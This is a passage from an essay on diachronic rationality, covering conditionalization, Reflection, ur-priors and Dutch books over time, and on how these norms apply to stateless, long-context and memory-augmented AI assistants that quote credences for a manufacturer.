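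An example from Podgorski applies to the write step. His friend Minnie loves to break promises, but superstition makes her keep any she makes on the thirteenth of the month. She promises to come to his party, and he knows that today is the thirteenth but is about to forget the date. His remaining evidence will then suggest that she won't come. Podgorski argues that he should still form the belief that she will, because he is better informed now than he will be later. Similarly, a session that is about to lose its context should store the conclusion that its full evidence supports, even if a later session couldn't reach it from the remaining notes.

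### A married couple and a single principal

In a 1991 article, David Christensen asked whether a married couple who disagree must be irrational because a bookmaker can profit from them jointly. Suppose the wife gives rain on Saturday a credence of 0.70 and the husband gives it 0.50. The bookmaker sells her a one-euro ticket on rain for 70 cents and buys one from him for 50 cents. If it rains, the bookmaker pays her a euro and collects a euro from him. If it stays dry, both tickets are worthless. The couple lose 20 cents either way. Yet each may have judged the weather sensibly, and marriage doesn't oblige them to agree. If their joint loss doesn't show irrationality, the joint loss of one person's earlier and later selves may not show it either.

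The couple already share their money, so having one manufacturer pay for all the assistant's bets can't by itself make the sessions irrational. But neither spouse can set the other's credences, while the manufacturer and its software suppliers control every session by choosing the weights, the instructions, the contents of the memory store and the trading rules. A sure loss is therefore a design fault, and the requirement to avoid it falls on the designer.

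The manufacturer benefits from coherent prices, which don't require coherent beliefs. The couple could keep their opinions and agree to bet only at 0.60, and the manufacturer could likewise make all its sessions quote one price. Coherent prices can still be badly wrong, so they protect the manufacturer only against sure losses.

### Whether a sure loss over time is a failing

Anthony DiGiovanni applies Hedden's view to decisions and denies that rationality requires anyone to avoid sure losses over time. On this view, your earlier and later selves share most of their values, but they have different evidence and no common standpoint. Your later self chooses only its own action and should choose the one that is best given its own values and evidence. Your earlier self should bind your later self, or refuse the first trade in a losing series, if it can. Merely intending your later self to act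 a certain way doesn't bind it.

DiGiovanni's main target is updateless decision theory, on which agents should follow the policy that looked best before they learned their situation. One test case is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in an open box only if it predicts that you will leave a second, smaller prize untouched. You see the million and can take both. Leaving the smaller prize is the better policy for someone who doesn't yet know what the boxes contain, but you do know. DiGiovanni argues that judging your choice from the standpoint of someone who doesn't know assumes what the updateless theorist has to prove.

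DiGiovanni allows that it may be useful to convince yourself of the updateless view in advance. But he worries that people appeal to an earlier standpoint even when no earlier self existed who could have made a commitment. For a deployed model, there were people who could have made one, since the developer trained the weights and the operator wrote the instructions before any session began. They can also do more than form an intention. For instance, they can program the trading software to reject certain offers. Even if DiGiovanni is right that Wednesday's session makes no mistake when it sells too cheaply by Monday's standards, the operator still has good reason to prevent the sale.

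Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, explains why such losses look irrational even if rationality imposes no requirements over time. Suppose you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap back. Doody suggests that people have a deep social need to tell flattering and plausible stories about themselves, and that the second swap needlessly spoils that story. If so, the impression of irrationality is poor evidence that a system without that need is irrational. The manufacturer can still object to the swaps because it lost ten cents on them.

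### Fixed weights as a starting distribution

If conditionalization isn't a basic requirement, something else has to explain why beliefs shouldn't jump about. Hedden's replacement uses an ur-prior *P*, a single starting distribution from which the credences for every body of evidence follow:

credence in *H* now = *P*(*H* given all the evidence you have now)

This formula doesn't include earlier credences. If your evidence grows from *E_1* to *E_1* and *E_2*, your credences move from *P*(*H* given *E_1*) to *P*(*H* given *E_1* and *E_2*), as conditionalization requires. If you forget *E_1*, it drops out of the formula, so the rule can handle the forgotten dinner and the traveller in Shangri-La.

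Christopher Meacham (2010) offers another substitute, which *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* compares with Hedden's. It uses your present opinion about what your previous credences were:

credence in *H* now = Σ_i (credence that your previous distribution was *p_i*) × *p_i*(*H* given the new evidence)

Suppose an unclear note leaves Wednesday's session 75% confident that Monday's distribution assigned delivery a probability of 0.80 given a dispatch notice, and 25% confident that it assigned 0.60. The session should then average the two probabilities, weighted by its confidence in each, which gives 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75. Few memory stores record enough to apply this rule, and a stateless session has no record.

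Hedden's rule suits stateless models better than it suits people. For people, he has to claim that only one ur-prior is rational, because otherwise a person could switch between several acceptable ones. Many philosophers reject that claim. Applying the rule to a stateless model doesn't require it, because the same weights produce the answers in every session, even if those weights are an accident of training.

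Podgorski also objects to Hedden that nobody has a suitable account of what a person's evidence is at a moment. If it consists of their beliefs, then when their beliefs fluctuate wildly, so does their evidence, and the rule permits the fluctuation. If it consists of their present experiences, it is too limited to support most of what people believe. A model's context, by contrast, is a definite piece of text, and an erratic answer can't change it until somebody adds that answer to it.

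Testing this standard does not require following any thread over time. Suppose that, in separate sessions, a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to a dispatch notice arriving, 0.80 to delivery if the notice arrives, and 0.30 to delivery if it does not. In a session with no information about the notice, the model should then assign delivery a probability of 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60. If it answers 0.70, no single probability distribution is consistent with all four answers.

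One difficulty in applying the ur-prior standard is that a language model's single distribution is over texts. Its next-token probabilities, each conditioned on the text so far, determine how likely every possible text is. Such a distribution can obey the laws of probability for texts and still make "60%" the likely answer after one wording and "50%" after another, although the two answers contradict each other about the delivery. Dragonevskiy proposes requiring a model to give the same credence only across wordings that the deployer has declared equivalent. Somebody therefore has to decide which contexts contain the same evidence before the standard can apply to them.

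Averaging over samples can restore agreement without restoring conditionalization. Suppose that, by chance, half of all sessions assign a probability of 0.90 to a notice arriving and 0.90 to delivery after a notice, while the other half assign 0.30 and 0.50. Each session is coherent and conditionalizes. Across sessions, the average credence in a notice is 0.60, and the average credence in "notice and delivery" is (0.81 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.48. The credence in delivery after a notice should be 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80, but the average answer is (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70. These are the figures from the dispatch notice example, so a bookmaker who deals with fresh sessions each time makes 6 cents on average.

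*Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* raises one more objection to Hedden. If a claim seemed true to you earlier, you remember this, and it now seems false, your total evidence appears to include both the claim and its negation. No probability distribution can be conditioned on a contradiction. A memory-augmented session faces this problem whenever it retrieves two conflicting notes, but it can avoid it by treating both notes as testimony.

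### Coherence within a context and between sessions

Coherence within a context requires the credences a model would state from one context to fit a single probability distribution. It has the strongest support of the six requirements, because the ordinary Dutch book needs no assumption about memory, identity or later sessions. All three versions of the assistant can be held to it, but full coherence is not a reasonable demand. The laws of probability require a credence of 0 in the claim that 8,051 is prime, since 8,051 = 83 × 97, but a model that has not yet tried any divisions may sensibly answer 30%. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a whole set of credences for coherence is NP-complete, so no practical method is known for large sets in general. It is more realistic to require coherence only within groups of claims up to a fixed size, because checking every such group is feasible.

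Agreement between sessions requires that sessions with the same evidence have the same credence. Hedden argues that evidence can't support a claim to two different degrees at once, and that anyone who thinks several answers are permissible must regard their own as arbitrary. The case is stronger for a model because its sessions share weights and a principal. The usual counterexample is a jury whose members disagree after hearing the same evidence, yet all seem reasonable. Hedden replies that jurors have different background knowledge and should converge once they learn that they disagree.

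Two sessions of one model have no such difference in background, but sampled reasoning can lead them to focus on different details, as jurors do. A firm may even want this, because averaging five forecasts reached by different lines of reasoning can give a better forecast than repeating one answer five times. The requirement therefore suits the firm's final quoted price better than each session's working estimate. It applies most clearly to stateless sessions and to separate long conversations that contain the same documents. Memory-augmented sessions often retrieve different notes, and then they needn't agree because their evidence differs.

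### Conditionalization and Reflection along a thread

Conditionalization along a thread requires each run to start from the earlier run's credences and revise them only in response to new information. An accuracy argument supports this requirement, as does the betting argument. Carr cites proofs by Greaves and Wallace (2006) and by Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) that conditionalization has the highest expected accuracy of all rules for responding to evidence, as judged by the agent's present credences.

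Those proofs assume that no information is lost, but Carr describes a case in which losing some is worthwhile. A coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of heads. You learn that it landed heads, so your credence that it is fair drops to 0.40. A colleague has learned whether it is fair but not how it landed. You can swap your credences for your colleague's, but you can't keep both.

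Under squared error, you expect an error of 0 about the toss and 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 about the coin. Your colleague makes no error about the coin, and has a credence in heads of 0.50 if it is fair and 0.75 if it is biased. Since you know it landed heads, you expect your colleague's error about the toss to be 0.40 × 0.50² + 0.60 × 0.25² = 0.1375. If both questions matter equally, you expect the swap to reduce your total error from 0.24 to 0.1375, although you lose evidence and so violate conditionalization. A memory store that deletes one note to make room for a more useful one also gains expected accuracy while violating conditionalization.

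The requirement applies well to a long context as long as the software doesn't cut or summarise the text. Even then, the later run should condition on the evidence rather than treat the earlier number as fixed. If Monday's 0.60 came from an arithmetic slip, a Wednesday session that updates from that number will preserve the slip, while one that works from all the evidence in the context will correct it. A model's persona may also change during a long conversation. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites several studies in which this happened over long dialogues and agent tasks. The requirement doesn't apply between stateless sessions, and in a memory-augmented thread it applies only as far as the notes preserve the evidence.

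Reflection requires your present credence to match the credence you expect to have later. In Hedden's example, an envelope on your desk contains your blood test results, and a trustworthy person says that you will be optimistic about your health once you open it. You should plainly be optimistic already. But the principle fails when your later self is drunk, has forgotten something or reasons badly.

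Hedden replaces the Reflection principle, on which you should defer to your future beliefs, with deference to experts. An expert is anyone who has all your evidence and more and evaluates it rationally. Your later self often qualifies, and your earlier self or a stranger can too. The requirement to defer follows from the laws of probability under strong assumptions, including that you and the expert have the same ur-prior (the prior held before any evidence) and that you are certain what it is. Two sessions with the same weights come closer to sharing an ur-prior than two people do, though sampling and prompt wording can still make their stated beliefs differ.

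By this test, a later stateless session is not an expert, because it lacks the information from Monday's session. A later run in the same long context is an expert if it updates well, but the overreaction that Igoe and colleagues measured is a reason to doubt that it will. A later memory-augmented session is an expert only if it updates well, its store has kept the relevant evidence, and its retriever finds that evidence.

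### Deference to notes and policies judged in advance

The fifth requirement is to trust notes according to their reliability, as one would trust testimony. Hedden's second thesis supports this requirement because it gives a session no special reason to believe its predecessor. He points out that a repeated claim counts for less when both statements have a common source, whether one person made them or two. The requirement applies equally to notes from the same model, a different model or a human colleague.

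A session can follow this rule and still go badly wrong. Hedden considers someone whose bias made them forget all the evidence against a belief. If the bias is now gone and they have no sign that it ever operated, he thinks their belief is rational, though they are worse off. Suppose a faulty write step drops every complaint about the supplier. A later session that reads only praise, with no hint of the fault, has good reason to trust the supplier. The manufacturer should repair the write step, since better reasoning in the session would not help.

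Deference is the central requirement for memory-augmented models. In a long context, it also applies to the model's own earlier answers, which are only as reliable as the calculations behind them. In a stateless session, it applies only to text that someone pastes in.

The last requirement applies to the complete policy that determines what every session does. No other available policy should leave the principal better off in every outcome. A policy fails this requirement if it lets a bookmaker carry out a diachronic Dutch book, because refusing all the bets would leave the principal better off whatever happened.

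A policy must be judged before its outcome is known. In one of Doody's examples, a game show contestant places a $50 voucher in one of two boxes before learning which contains the holiday she prefers. She puts it in box B because there is a five-sixths chance that the holiday is there, but it turns out to be in box A. She takes that box and loses the voucher. She would have done better to put the voucher in box A, but when she chose, neither placement was better in every outcome, so her policy passes. Similarly, a manufacturer that orders a backup batch of brackets has not made a mistake just because the original batch then arrives on time.

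The best argument for this requirement is that one principal bears all the gains and losses and someone chooses the policy on its behalf. DiGiovanni's open boxes are a counterexample if the requirement applies to the later self, who can see the million dollars, but not if it applies to the person who programs the chooser beforehand. But the requirement is weak. A policy of paying 99 cents for any ticket on the brackets' delivery satisfies it, because the policy gains a cent when they arrive, yet it would still ruin the manufacturer if they arrived only 60% of the time.

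This requirement applies to all three systems whenever one principal pays for every session. If the sessions are stateless and identical, the operator can only choose a policy that gives every session the same instructions, as in the absent-minded driver problem. If the system has a memory store, the policy also includes what the system writes and retrieves.

| Requirement | Stateless | Long context | Memory-augmented |
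|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence within a context | Applies | Applies | Applies, including to claims in retrieved notes |
| Agreement between sessions with the same evidence | Applies, mainly to quoted prices | Applies between separate conversations | Applies only if sessions retrieve equivalent notes |
| Conditionalization along a thread | Applies only within one session | Applies while the text stays complete | Applies as far as notes preserve the evidence |
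| Reflection towards later sessions | Usually fails, since later sessions lack the evidence | Applies if later runs update well | Applies if later sessions also retrieve the evidence |
| Deference to notes by reliability | Applies only to pasted text | Applies to the model's earlier answers | Central |
| Policy that no alternative beats in every outcome | Binds the operator | Binds the operator | Binds the operator, including in the design of the store |

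### Whether to train models for coherence

Developers could build coherence into the weights or into the software around them. Pres and colleagues favour the first approach in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026). In the most common method they describe, the developer has the model generate many answers, keeps those that pass a consistency check, and trains the model on them. The developer can repeat this cycle, making consistent answers more likely each time. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* describes related work that trains models to behave the same when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue.

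The best reason for such training is that ordinary training never compares a model's answers in two contexts. Dragonevskiy's experiments support this. A penalty for wrong answers alone reduced incoherence between a claim and its negation by a factor of about 2.4, but the improvement across question formats came from the penalty on a trader's profit.

A consistency check can't detect answers that are coherent but wrong. When Dragonevskiy trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its measured incoherence fell almost to zero, but part of the apparent gain was overconfidence, because the model had become nearly certain about most items. Dragonevskiy also points out that the self-consistency methods Pres and colleagues discuss reward agreement between samples, not coherence between related claims. A model that always assigns 60% to delivery and 60% to failure is perfectly consistent across samples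 but still loses 20 cents on every pair of tickets.

In *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose leaving the language model as it is and adding a separate controller. They think making the model itself a Bayesian reasoner would take too much computation and is conceptually unclear. The controller keeps credences about the few things that matter to the task, treats each output from a model or tool as an observation, updates by Bayes' theorem, and picks the action with the highest expected value.

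In the manufacturer's case, the controller would store the credence of 0.60 that the delivery will arrive on time. When the model reported a dispatch notice, the controller would raise this to 0.80, using records of how often on-time and late suppliers send notices. It could also calculate when to look for more information. Suppose a backup batch costs 300 euros and running out of brackets costs 1,000. At a credence of 0.60, doing nothing would cost 400 euros on average, so the controller should order the batch. If a phone call would settle whether the supplier will be late, the manufacturer would need the batch only 40% of the time, at an average cost of 120 euros. The call is therefore worth up to 180 euros.

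Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that the controller may misestimate how informative a model's messages are, and that repeated calls can produce evidence that isn't independent. They recommend cautious updates, checks against real outcomes, and referring doubtful cases to a person. They concede that ordinary prompting works well for short or low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that an explicit Bayesian layer is necessary. Their worked examples are untested designs.

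The controller seems the better investment for decisions that recur and have a price, such as whether to order a backup batch. It keeps its credences between sessions, and an operator can inspect and correct them without retraining. But it can track only what someone has included. If a buyer asks whether a new supplier's excuse is believable, the controller may have no credence to update, and the consistency of the answer then depends on the model's weights and the context.
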